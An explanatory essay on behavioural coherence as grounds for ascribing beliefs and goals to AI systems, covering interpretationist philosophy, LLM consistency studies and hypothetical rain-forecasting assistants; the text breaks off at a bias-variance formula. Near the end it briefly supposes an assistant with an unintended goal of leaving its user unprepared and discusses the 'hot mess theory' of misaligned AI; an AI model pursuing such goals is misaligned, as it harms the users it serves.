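# Behavioural coherence as a criterion for ascribing beliefs and goals to AI systems

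## Ascribing beliefs and goals, and the kinds of consistency that bear on it

Behavioural coherence is the degree to which a system's responses across different situations fit one set of beliefs and goals. Philosophers, and more recently computer scientists and economists, use it to decide when it makes sense to ascribe beliefs and goals to artificial systems, especially large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Ascribing a belief to a system means saying, rightly or wrongly, that the system has it.

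The practice of ascribing beliefs and goals comes from the way people explain one another's behaviour. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, their article for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, ask why Sydney walked to the fridge. She thought there was beer in it, and she wanted one. Neither the belief nor the desire explains the walk alone, since a person who wants beer but thinks the fridge is empty won't go. Together, they also lead us to expect that Sydney will say yes if asked whether there is any beer, and that she will be surprised if the fridge is empty. If neither expectation held, we would start to doubt our explanation of the walk.

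People now talk about language models in the same way. A programmer might say that the model thinks the file is in another folder, or that it is trying to get the tests to pass. Whether such remarks are worth making depends on how far the model's other responses support them.

### Belief, credence, desire and information

In philosophy, a belief is the attitude of taking something to be true. It need not be weighty or conscious at the time; most people believe that they have heads without thinking about it. Someone who believes something tends to act as though it were true. Philosophers disagree about what else belief involves. Some require a stored representation in the head, while interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs if ascribing them explains its behaviour well.

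Beliefs come in degrees, and a credence is a degree of belief given as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), standard approaches equate a person's credence with the most they would, or should, pay for a bet that returns 1 unit if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed has a credence of 0.75 that it is open, and should pay up to 75 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it is. But betting and believing match only loosely. A person holding one ticket in a large lottery may put the chance of losing at 0.9999 and still treat the matter as open. A credence also doesn't have to be stored in the head as a number. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, assume that an agent can have credence 1/3 in rain tomorrow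 without any inner sentence about rain labelled "1/3".

The most widely held theory of desire ties it to action. On the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) presents as the more sophisticated one, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. If Janet desires a yellow mango, she is disposed to go to the fridge, the shop or a friend, depending on where she thinks the mangoes are. Without the reference to belief, a woman with a tendency to stutter would count as desiring to stutter. Rival theories tie desire to pleasure, to seeing something as good, to attention or to learning from reward, but the action-based theory is the easiest to apply to a system known mainly by its outputs. Writers on AI usually say "goal" where philosophers say "desire", but the difference matters little.

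These definitions are circular, because what a belief leads someone to do depends on what they want, and what a desire leads them to do depends on what they believe. A man who leaves his umbrella at home may expect a dry day, or he may like getting wet. A single action therefore never establishes what someone believes or what they want. Only a series of responses, in situations that vary what is at stake and what is known, can narrow down both, which is why consistency across situations matters so much.

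An information state is the information, true or false, that a system has available to guide a given task. Elga and Rayo explain why the definition must mention a task with an example from the early 1980s, when hackers prized reverse phone books, which list subscribers by number instead of by name. The reverse book holds the same listings as the ordinary one, but a hacker who has only a number can use the reverse book at once and would have to read hundreds of pages of the ordinary one. In the same way, a person or a machine can have information for one purpose and lack it for another. Philosophers speak of fragmentation when different parts of a system's information guide its behaviour in different contexts. An elicitation is the procedure a researcher chooses to draw out a belief or preference, such as a question or a forced choice.

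### Useful, true, conscious

People who argue about whether a chatbot "really believes" something are often arguing about different questions. One is whether ascribing the belief helps predict the chatbot's behaviour. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) ask only whether ascribing a belief lets an observer foresee what a model will do in new circumstances, and set aside what belief fundamentally is. Another question is whether the ascription is true. People say that a car doesn't want to start without thinking that it has wants. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers uses "quasi-belief" and "quasi-desire" for states ascribed on behavioural grounds, which lets people discuss behaviour without settling whether the ascriptions are true.

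A third issue is consciousness, or whether there is anything it feels like to be the system. The blogger pauldfr, in *What does it mean to have a mind?*, separates this from the other two, using the example of blindsight. People with blindsight report no visual experience after damage to the visual cortex, yet they can find their way around a space by looking. Information appears to guide them without their being aware of it, although some researchers reply that blindsight is very faint conscious vision. The philosopher Galen Strawson, however, holds that nothing can have a desire unless it is conscious, and anyone who agrees will read every ascription below as a quasi-belief or quasi-desire at most. Tests of behavioural coherence do not measure consciousness, and the rest of the discussion leaves it aside.

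The criterion is that the better a system's responses across situations fit one set of beliefs and goals, the stronger the case for ascribing those beliefs and goals to it.

Three words in this criterion need explaining. "One" matters because an observer who may add a new belief for every response can fit any behaviour, but the resulting set of beliefs only lists the responses. "Better" makes the criterion a matter of degree, with no threshold. The upper extreme is the expected-utility maximiser, an ideal agent whose every choice fits a single set of credences and a single scale of values. "Fit" does not depend on being right. Imel and Qi (2026) note in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* that a system which answers 0.5 to every yes-or-no question is perfectly consistent but useless. Believers should also respond to new evidence, so a change of mind does not count against a system that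 has learned something in between, such as an assistant that raises its estimate of rain after seeing a new radar image.

### Five kinds of consistency

"Consistent" covers several things that researchers test separately:

- The same answer on repetition. An assistant that puts the chance of rain at 70% gives 70% again when the identical question arrives a minute later.
- The same answer across rewordings. "Will it rain tomorrow?" and "Is it going to rain tomorrow?" get the same reply. A change that comes from wording alone, with the problem itself unchanged, is a framing effect.
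- Consistency among beliefs. Answers to different questions respect logic and probability, so that 70% for rain goes with 30% for no rain.
- Consistency among preferences. Choices fit one ranking: an assistant that would sooner have its user dry than punctual, and punctual than well dressed, would sooner have the user dry than well dressed.
- Consistency between what is said and what is done. An assistant that reports a 70% chance of rain also bets and plans as though rain were likely.

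In an example from Smolin and Wilder, a model puts an event at 60% and then turns down a bet on it at 2:1 odds. A dollar staked would win two dollars with probability 0.6 and be lost with probability 0.4, for an average gain of 80 cents, so the refusal looks odd. But it may not show that the model had no belief, since a dislike of gambling would produce the same refusal. Economists have long seen the same gap between what people say and what they do, and they distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which show in their choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models by comparing the principles a model gives in reply to general prompts with its decisions in detailed scenarios.

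A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. Imel and Qi gave three small open models pairs of claims of which exactly one had to be true, such as "the token is red" and "the token is blue" where no other colour was possible. The probabilities a model assigned to the two claims should have added up to one, but in all three models they often did not, and the discrepancy was two to ten times as large as the change produced by paraphrasing a claim. On a separate set of 2,304 cases from a simulated social network, Qwen3-4B, one of the three models, assigned probabilities that summed to 1.18 on average. Testing only with paraphrases would have made the models look far more consistent than they were. The models have three or four billion parameters and are much weaker than the best available in 2026, so the results are better evidence that the tests differ than of how well strong models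 do on them.

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that most of the models it covered changed their answers when questions were reworded, and that even the most consistent models were not perfectly so. Some of the consistent models were also often wrong. The inconsistency should not be very surprising because, as *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, nobody explicitly trains a language model to keep a coherent set of probabilities over everything it might be asked. Any coherence has to arise in some other way, and the paper treats departures from it as something to study.

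### Why a language model's answers vary

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every candidate token, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. The chosen token joins the text and affects the next draw, so one early difference can lead to two very different answers. A setting called temperature controls how spread out the probabilities are. The program divides the scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so if "yes" has a 70% chance against 30% for "no" at temperature 1, it has a nearly 99% chance at temperature 0.2. At temperature 0 the program always picks the most likely token. Even then, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes, commercial services do not always return the same answer.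 LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) attributes this mainly to the way servers batch different users' requests together. The size of the batch changes the order in which the machine adds numbers, and rounding makes the sum depend on that order. Engineers can fix this, at least on their own machines. Users of a commercial model may not even be able to change the temperature. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026, accepts only a temperature of 1.0, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*. The probabilities also depend on all the text so far, which includes the wording of the prompt, any standing instructions, the earlier conversation and the model's own unfinished answer.

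The source of variation in a system's answers affects what that variation shows. Averaging over many runs removes the effect of sampling, but not the effect of wording or context. Temperature also affects the published figures on repetition. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports tests in which three models answered two survey items ten times in the role of a described respondent, at temperature 0.2. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.97 or more on both items, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one and 0.77 on the other. The low temperature partly explains the high scores, so the variation in GPT-5.4-mini's answers is more informative.

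When a model is asked whether it will rain, there is some probability that its next token will be "yes". That probability need not match the one the model states in its answer, such as "70%", when asked how likely rain is.

### Four rain assistants

Four hypothetical forecasting assistants have the same weather data on the same evening. Users ask each one about tomorrow's rain in three ways: a direct question about how likely rain is; a bet, in which the assistant states the most it would pay for a ticket worth $1 if it rains; and a decision about whether the user should take an umbrella. For the user, carrying the umbrella is as bad as losing $1, and getting soaked is as bad as losing $5. If the probability of rain is p, going without the umbrella is as bad on average as losing $5p, so the umbrella is worth taking when p is above 0.2. Every assistant has instructions to make money on the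 bet and to spare the user trouble. This is meant to hold their goals fixed, so that their answers are evidence of what they believe.

| Assistant | Direct question | Bet | Umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any figure from 0 to 100%, new each time | Any price from nothing to $1, new each time | Take it or leave it, as if by a coin toss |
| Swayed | 80% if asked about the "risk" of rain, 10% if asked about the "chance" | 80 cents if the ticket is "insurance", 10 cents if it is a "gamble" | Take it if the user mentions a soaking, leave it if the user mentions carrying |
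| Divided | 70%, however the user asks | 40 cents, however the user describes the ticket | Leave it, however the user asks |
| Steady | 70%, however the user asks | 70 cents, however the user describes the ticket | Take it, however the user asks |

What could anyone say about what each of them believes?

The random assistant's figures for rain average 50% over many evenings, and so do its figures for a dry day. These averages sum to 100%, but individual pairs of answers generally do not. Imel and Qi calculate that if a system answers 0.2 or 0.8 at random to each of two complementary questions, its averages sum to exactly one, while each pair of answers misses by 0.3 on average. This leaves open whether the random assistant thinks rain is as likely as not or thinks nothing about rain at all.

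An observer who has learned the swayed assistant's trigger words can predict its every reply without mentioning the weather. One might say that the assistant alternates between two beliefs, or that it has no beliefs and merely reacts to words.

The divided assistant is just as predictable once the observer knows which task is coming. But it states 70% in conversation, prices the bet at 40 cents, and leaves its user empty-handed, which implies a credence of 20% or less. A single credence combined with the goals it was given would not produce all three. The assistant may hold three beliefs, each available for only one task. Or it may hold one belief and misreport it, or have some dislike of betting that its instructions failed to remove.

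A single number, 0.7, accounts for all three answers in the steady assistant's row. The answers would be just as consistent if the sky were clear and the number badly wrong. They leave open whether the assistant believes that rain is likely or whether saying so is only the shortest way to describe what it does. It is also uncertain how well they predict a fourth answer, such as what the assistant would say if its user asked whether to cancel a picnic.

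## The argument that interpretable behaviour makes a believer

Interpretationists think that the choice between really having a belief and merely being well described as having it is often a false one. On their view, if a system's behaviour makes good enough sense as the behaviour of something that believes rain is likely, then the system does believe it. The reasoning is roughly this:

1. Beliefs and desires are whatever states explain behaviour in the way that everyday psychology does.
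2. They explain behaviour only by making it rational, which means showing that it was a sensible thing to do for someone with those beliefs and desires.
3. So a system has certain beliefs and desires when ascribing them makes its behaviour come out rational, well enough and better than the alternatives would.

Coherence enters the argument through the premise about rationality. Many things explain behaviour without being beliefs. A list of trigger words fully explains the swayed assistant's answers, but it doesn't make them sensible, because the word "risk" is no reason to expect more rain. A belief is supposed to supply a reason, and a reason for one action is usually a reason for others. Anyone who explains taking the umbrella by a belief that the chance of rain is 70% must therefore accept that the same belief justifies paying up to 70 cents for the ticket.

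The step to the conclusion is more doubtful. Someone could accept both premises and add that beliefs explain behaviour because they are physical states in the head that cause it. A good fit between ascribed beliefs and behaviour would then be only fallible evidence of such states. Interpretationists need the stronger claim that there is nothing more to having a belief than its place in the best rationalising explanation of behaviour.

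### Davidson and Lewis

The American philosopher Donald Davidson came to this argument through language. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), he considers an interpreter who doesn't understand a speaker's language and wants to know what all its sentences mean, a task philosophers call radical interpretation. The interpreter can't start with a detailed list of the speaker's beliefs, because finding out in detail what someone believes normally requires understanding what they say. So the interpreter has to work out meanings and beliefs together.

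Suppose the speaker assents to a sentence whenever it rains. The sentence may mean that it is raining, or that the sun is out if the speaker is always wrong about the weather. Davidson addressed this ambiguity with the principle of charity, by which the interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right about obvious things, and assigns meanings to fit. An interpreter who allowed any amount of error and contradiction could make any sentence mean anything, and would have no grounds for saying what the speaker's beliefs were about. Davidson compared interpretation to decision theory, where beliefs and desires have to be worked out together from a long run of choices.

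David Lewis (1974) posed a similar problem in *Radical Interpretation*. He supposes that we know all the facts about a man called Karl as a physical system, including the masses and charges of his particles, his physical history, and what depends causally on what. The problem is to work out from these facts what Karl believes and desires and what his sentences mean. Because the facts include causal dependences, they cover what Karl would do in situations he never encounters, and a good interpretation has to fit that behaviour too.

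Lewis uses two principles to infer Karl's beliefs and desires from physical facts about him. Under the rationalisation principle, we should ascribe beliefs and desires that make Karl's behaviour maximise his expected utility. Under Lewis's version of charity, we should ascribe the beliefs and desires we would have in Karl's place, if we shared his history, reasoned from evidence in our usual way and started from our usual basic values. If a man goes out without an umbrella, rationalisation alone would allow that he loves getting soaked, but charity favours saying that he expects a dry day. Charity also allows him to be mistaken, because in his place we might have read the same bad forecast.

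Lewis prefers to settle Karl's beliefs and desires first, and then to work out what his sentences mean by assuming that he is generally truthful. This order is hard to apply to a chatbot, which does almost nothing but produce sentences. It is also hard to know what we would believe "in the place of" a system that has processed more text than any person could read but lacks ordinary experience of the physical world. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis conceded that he had stated his problem too individualistically, because Karl belongs to a kind and facts about its other members bear on what his states are.

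### Dennett's intentional stance

In *True Believers*, Daniel Dennett (1981) treats interpretation as a method of prediction and distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one applies the laws of physics to what the thing is made of. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as designed, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

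Dennett's rule for ascribing beliefs is to credit the system with all the truths relevant to its interests that its experience has made available. This is why we don't readily accept "I didn't know the gun was loaded" from someone who watched the loading. An interpreter who ascribes a false belief needs a special explanation of how the system came to hold it, and that explanation will contain mostly true beliefs. A man who wrongly believes that there is a snake on the barstool is right that he is in a bar and that there is a barstool in front of him. The interpreter also starts by assuming that the system is ideally rational, believing everything that follows from its beliefs and never contradicting itself, and then assumes less rationality as circumstances require.

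Dennett holds that any system is a believer in the fullest sense of the word if this method yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour. The system has a particular belief if that belief is part of the interpretation that best predicts its behaviour. He allows that the method works at least a little on clams, on apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come, and even on lightning.

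Dennett argues that the intentional stance predicts nothing new when applied to a lectern. Suppose the lectern he is speaking from believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational lectern with these attitudes would stay put, and it does, but we already knew it would and chose the attitudes to match. With a chess computer, the intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict the next move. Even when it can't single one out, it usually narrows the legal moves to a handful.

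### McCarthy's thermostat

The thermostat is a harder case, because it does do something. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, published two years before *True Believers*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) used it to argue that people can properly ascribe beliefs to machines. He calls an ascription legitimate when it expresses the same information about a machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. He holds that ascription is most straightforward for simple machines whose workings we know, but most useful when we know little about how a machine works.

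McCarthy lists what makes one way of ascribing beliefs and goals to a machine better than another. It should ascribe to the machine the obvious consequences of its other beliefs. The machine's beliefs should change sensibly as information arrives, be as consistent as possible, and lead it to do what it believes will achieve its goals. The ascription should also be economical, so a stone gets no beliefs because it does nothing.

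McCarthy's example is a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the set temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise does nothing. He ascribes to it three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK, but no opinion on whether the heat is on or who won the Battle of Waterloo. These ascriptions meet his standards, though he grants that nobody needs them to understand a thermostat. They are a little more useful in a story about his own house. When it got too hot upstairs, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that the rooms were cold, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. Neither was mistaken, and the fault was a stuck valve, which had kept a controller from shutting off the hot water when it "tried" to.

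McCarthy agrees only partly with the interpretationists. He defines belief in terms of a machine's internal states as well as its outputs, because a belief may never show in behaviour, as when someone thinks another person is thick-headed but is too polite to say so.

Many readers will feel that a view is mistaken if it implies that thermostats have beliefs. Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests that talk of beliefs and desires is legitimate only when it unifies episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. Sydney's walk to the fridge, her "yes" when asked about beer and her surprise at an empty shelf have little in common physically, but her belief that there is beer in the fridge connects them. A thermostat's behaviour doesn't need to be unified in this way, because a single simple mechanism already explains everything it does.

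Dennett prefers to call the thermostat a believer of the most degenerate sort. Engineers could use the same device to regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so there is little reason to say that its states are about temperature in particular. Suppose the device could also see occupants shivering, hear their complaints, know that Winnipeg is cold in December, and buy its own fuel. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do and the number of interpretations that fit it. Dennett sees no particular moment at which real belief begins. McCarthy's comparison with codebreaking makes a similar point, in that a very short coded message may have two quite different solutions, but a long one almost never does.

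I think Bennett and Dennett are closer here than they seem. The thermostat's behaviour is perfectly coherent, but the thermostat does so little that coherence is easy to achieve. A good fit between behaviour and the ascribed beliefs and goals counts for more when the behaviour is varied.

### Whether belief depends on the observer

An engineer who understands how a thermostat works can predict what it will do without ascribing beliefs to it, and a clever enough observer might be able to predict us in the same way. Dennett credits this objection to the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined Martians so good at physics that they can predict every human movement from the motions of particles. If we are believers only because the intentional stance is useful for predicting us, then we are believers to one another but mere mechanisms to the Martians, and whether we have beliefs would depend on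 the observer's limitations.

Dennett replies that observers are free to adopt the stance or not, but how well it would work if they did is an objective matter. Suppose a Martian predicts every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as the broker orders 500 shares of General Motors. The Martian may still fail to notice that countless other movements, by this broker or another, would have had the same effect on the market. All of these movements are ways of ordering 500 shares, and an observer who doesn't see this has missed a real pattern.

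Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, uses the mathematics of information to say when a pattern is real. His example is a grid of 900 black or white dots that shows a row of black squares with some random errors, or noise. Sending the grid dot by dot takes 900 bits. On his test, a pattern exists in the data if some description of the data is shorter than this full listing, even if no one ever finds that description.

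A rough calculation shows how much noise a pattern can contain before it is lost. Ten bits are enough to identify any one of 900 dots. If nine dots are wrong, a sender can state the rule for the squares and list the exceptions in 90 bits, compared with 900 bits for the whole grid. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, listing them takes 2,250 bits, which is worse than sending the whole grid. But a more efficient code that uses the fact that most dots still follow the rule needs only about 730 bits plus the rule. The pattern is still there, though it saves much less. If half the dots are wrong, the rule no longer saves any bits.

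Dennett points out that calling the whole grid "F" and transmitting that one letter is not real compression, because a general system would need a name for every possible grid of 900 dots, and the longest of those names would take 900 bits. An interpreter who invents a new belief for every response likewise fails to compress the behaviour.

His most striking example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one simple rule about how many of their neighbours are on. Mathematicians have shown that a large enough arrangement of cells can work as a general-purpose computer, so some arrangement could play chess. It might need about ten trillion cells, which would stretch for three kilometres on a screen with one-millimetre pixels. An observer could predict its future perfectly by applying the rule to every cell, but this would take an enormous amount of computation. An observer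 who realised that it was playing chess could predict its next move by looking for a good one. This method would sometimes fail, because the program might play badly or stray cells might break it, but it would take vastly less computation.

The test is a good answer to the Martians, since whether a shorter description exists doesn't depend on whether anyone needs it. But it doesn't distinguish beliefs from other patterns. The swayed assistant's list of trigger words is also much shorter than a record of its replies, and a formula for the tides is much shorter than a record of the tides. To get from a real pattern to a belief, Dennett still needs the premise that beliefs make behaviour rational.

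The test also doesn't always pick out a single interpretation. Dennett imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella. Their accounts agree in outline but differ in detail, and each interpreter treats their own failed predictions as noise. Brown may predict that Ella will kill herself and Jones that she won't, yet over the years they may do about equally well. Dennett holds that in such a case both patterns are real and no deeper fact makes one of them the truth about Ella. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that philosophers in this tradition generally deny that there is a unique correct way to settle what someone means and believes. Davidson thought this was as harmless as being able to give one temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius. Dennett's version is more disturbing, because Brown and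 Jones can make conflicting predictions about what Ella will do, whereas switching between temperature scales never changes a prediction.

So the observer can choose which of two equally good patterns to use, but doesn't decide whether either pattern exists. The choice is practical and may depend on how serious mistakes would be and how much effort the observer can spare.

### Real beliefs or a convenient way of talking

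Interpretationists have not always claimed that the beliefs they ascribe are real. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, criticise a consensus Dennett sketched in 1987 that, strictly speaking, there are no beliefs or desires, though in practice we can't do without talking about them. Dennett had earlier called such states idealised fictions. He later compared them to centres of gravity, which are abstract points that physicists nonetheless take seriously. If ascription is only a convenience, the argument's conclusion is only that it is useful to talk as if the system had beliefs.

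The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman reject this reading in favour of a view they call objective interpretationism. They compare psychology with geology. On their view, tectonic plates exist if the best geological theory includes them, and it includes them if they help to explain what geologists observe. Psychology's data are behaviour, so beliefs and desires exist exactly when the best theory of behaviour includes them. Goldstein and Lederman see no more reason to call beliefs "as if" states than to call tectonic plates "as if" objects. They also do not require a believer to have structured internal representations. With language models, they apply the view to single conversations rather than to the model as a whole.

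The two readings would have different implications if engineers could one day predict a chatbot's every word without mentioning beliefs. If ascription is a convenience, the reason for it might then disappear. For an objective interpretationist, the chatbot would still have its beliefs as long as they belonged to the best theory of what it does. This difference depends on what "best" means. If the best theory is just the one we find most convenient, the two views are the same. Geologists seem to judge theories by more than convenience, including how much they explain and how simply, and objective interpretationism needs psychology to have such standards too.

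A critic may reply that geologists believe in tectonic plates because plates are lumps of rock that push things around, whereas a belief that need not correspond to any particular structure seems unlikely to cause anything. Dennett answers this in *Real Patterns* with the example of a restaurant that puts up a sign reading "Free Lunch" in English. The sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because more passers-by in New York will come to believe that lunch is free. Changing the colour of the letters will affect the crowd much less than changing what readers take them to mean. Scientists ordinarily use experiments like these to find causes, and by that standard the belief is a cause, whatever its form in the brain. I find this persuasive as far as it goes, but it doesn't explain how beliefs move bodies.

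Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, apply interpretationism to a puzzle about chatbots. Language models sometimes coin a new name for a new thing. This is hard to explain if a model is like a library or photocopier, whose output gets its meaning from the human texts it was made from, because no earlier text gave the new name its meaning. The puzzle is solved if the model has intentions, and interpretationists can say that it does without claiming that it is conscious. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, take a more demanding approach and examine internal representations as well as dispositions to act. That approach will appeal to anyone who thinks a machine could produce the right behaviour in the wrong way, for instance by looking up every reply in a vast table. Chalmers's notion of "quasi-belief" allows such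 states to be ascribed without settling this dispute.

### Irrational believers

People aren't very rational, which is an obvious problem for the premise that beliefs explain behaviour only by making it rational. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, an essay first published in 1981, describes a boy at a lemonade stand who gives a customer two cents too little change. If we had to treat the boy as perfectly rational, we would have to conclude that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or that he is a cheat. Most of us would say that he is bad at sums. Stich also describes an astronaut who sees an asteroid through the window, forgets to allow for its gravity and sends the craft into a spin, and a man who buys a chocolate bar knowing that chocolate gives him a week of painful hives. We explain what all three do by ordinary beliefs and desires. If only an ideally rational system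 could have beliefs, such explanations would be nonsense, and so would much of the psychology of human error.

Dennett sometimes defends the ideal of perfect rationality and sometimes relaxes it. In its defence, he says that when a prediction fails, we look first for something the person didn't know or an aim we had overlooked, and that if someone really does seem to hold contradictory beliefs, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe. He compared writing a tolerance for error into the theory of belief to adding a rule that a game of chess may contain a certain number of illegal moves. Elsewhere he says that people start by assuming perfect rationality and correct that assumption with what they have learned about human weakness, though the ideal remains the underlying framework.

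Stich prefers the relaxed answer, and it seems clearly better to me. It also helps explain the boy's mistake at the lemonade stand. To call the mistake a slip in arithmetic, we have to assume that he knows what a quarter is, knows the price and means to give the right change. We can recognise his error only because so much else about him makes sense. But the relaxed answer weakens the premise, since beliefs now need only make behaviour rational enough, and philosophers who write about "minimal rationality" have had to work out how much rationality is enough.

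Dennett suggests that the intentional stance works on people because natural selection designed us to believe what we ought to believe. Stich objects that selection favours useful beliefs, which need not be true or well reasoned. An animal that falls ill once after eating a berry may do well to treat all similar food as poisonous, even if most of it is harmless. Language models did not evolve by natural selection, so Dennett's argument does not apply to them, and we have to test how rational they are.

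Stich's own proposal drops the ideal altogether. He thinks that when we say someone believes it will rain, we are saying that they are in a state similar to the one that would lead us to say "it will rain" and mean it. To show that we judge others against ourselves, faults included, he describes two workers at a plant where something goes wrong. Oscar, an engineer, failed to see that his data implied an equation that indicated danger, but the theorem linking them was proved only six months later. Otto had memorised the instruction to evacuate when the red light flashes. He says that he saw the light, remembered the instruction and was paying attention, but that it never occurred to him to order an evacuation. Each man missed a conclusion that followed from what he knew and that an ideally rational agent would have drawn. Yet we excuse Oscar and can hardly believe Otto, because we can imagine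 making Oscar's mistake but not Otto's.

Stich's account better describes how people talk about one another. Its drawback as a standard for machines is that it makes belief depend more on the observer than Dennett's does. Creatures who made Otto's kind of mistake every day would find him easy to understand. A machine might prove difficult theorems and then get a sum wrong that a child could do. Few people can imagine failing in that way, so on Stich's account we would have trouble saying what the machine believed about the sum. On Dennett's account, the answer would depend on whether ascribing some belief about those numbers still predicted what else the machine did with them.

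## Random failure and consistent error

A machine that gets a simple multiplication wrong may give the same wrong answer every time or a new one on each attempt. If it always answers 57 when asked for 7 times 8, we might say it believes that this is the product. We would then expect it to answer that seven boxes of eight eggs hold 57 eggs, and we could test whether it does. If it answers 57, then 12, then 431, ascribing a belief about the product to it would not help us predict its next answer.

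The random rain assistant is the extreme case. Its answers contain no pattern by Dennett's test, although an observer might ascribe to it a credence of 0.5 because its figures average 50%. Guessing 50 every evening misses its actual figure by 25 points on average. No other fixed guess does better, but only because 50 is the middle of the scale, and the same would be true in a drought or a thunderstorm. A credence of 0.5 also doesn't help to predict what the assistant will pay for the ticket or say about the umbrella. Davidson's principle of charity doesn't help to interpret its answers, because no set of beliefs would make them consistent.

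Real systems are rarely this disordered at every level. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports tests in which agents (language models that act by calling software tools) received identical requests repeatedly. Their average consistency score was 0.87 for the choice and order of tools, but 0.69 for the details passed to those tools. The agents got 90% of tasks right where the choice and order of tools were stable, compared with 61% where they were not. Variation in the details had no detectable effect on success. An interpreter could reasonably ascribe a plan to such an agent and treat variation in the details as noise.

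### When the error is always the same

Suppose a fifth rain assistant has data that support a 70% chance of rain, but it says 10%, offers 10 cents for the ticket and tells its user to leave the umbrella at home. It is badly wrong, but a single credence of 0.1 explains all three answers, just as 0.7 explains the steady assistant's. We would naturally say that it has a false belief.

Suppose one answer were different, and the assistant offered 70 cents for the ticket. One explanation is that it expects rain and wants its user to go out unprepared, a goal nobody intended it to have. An observer who had seen only its answer to the direct question could not have distinguished the false belief from this unintended goal. Either would make the assistant predictable, but they lead to different predictions about what it would do if, for example, its user asked for help buying a raincoat.

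Programming agents provide real examples. *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) describes a bug report about Astropy, an astronomy library that silently converted some of the data its users added to tables. The correct fix was to remove the conversion, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept it and added a warning in all five attempts. GPT-5 misread the report in the same way. It makes sense to say that both models took the report as a request for a warning.

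### The hot mess theory

Many arguments about the dangers of advanced AI assume that a very intelligent system would pursue a single goal relentlessly. If that goal differed even slightly from what its makers intended, a problem known as misalignment, the result could be disastrous. The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) doubted that such a system would be so single-minded. He pointed out that people, apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, constantly change their aims and sabotage themselves. He proposed the "hot mess theory", which holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

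To test his hypothesis, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 acquaintances who had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both, and did not tell them what the hypothesis was. Four of them listed machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people then ranked the 60 entries by intelligence, and a different six ranked them by coherence. (One person both supplied a list and ranked by intelligence.) Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, the entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

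This is weak evidence about behaviour, and Sohl-Dickstein presented it as a pilot. His raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence. He also suggested that people may find clever creatures harder to understand, so that a crow looks less coherent than a sea anemone because we can follow fewer of its plans.

Another problem is that his question asked them about two things at once: how well a single fixed utility function would explain the entity's behaviour, and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. In a later forum discussion, one commenter pointed out that a thermostat easily beats Google on the first. Google has many largely unrelated goals, but it may pursue each of them quite well. The survey may therefore have measured how simple an entity's goals are, and we have already seen that it is easy for a thermostat to be coherent.

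Sohl-Dickstein thought his results should make people worry less about an AI with a misaligned goal. A commenter in the forum discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* objected that this follows only if powerful agents must be more coherent than weaker ones to harm them. Sohl-Dickstein had acknowledged that a less coherent agent could be more effective. In his rough formula, effectiveness is total capability multiplied by the fraction that the agent applies coherently, so an agent with ten times the capability and half the coherence would be five times as effective.

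### Splitting error into bias and variance

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to replace these opinions with measurements. The team, which included Sohl-Dickstein, did the work through a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

Their method starts from a standard result in statistics. Suppose a researcher puts the same question to a model many times. The average answer may be some distance from the correct one, and the individual answers may scatter around that average. The squared distance from the average to the correct answer is the squared bias. The average squared distance from the individual answers to their own average is the variance. Together they make up the whole of the average squared error:

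error = bias² + variance

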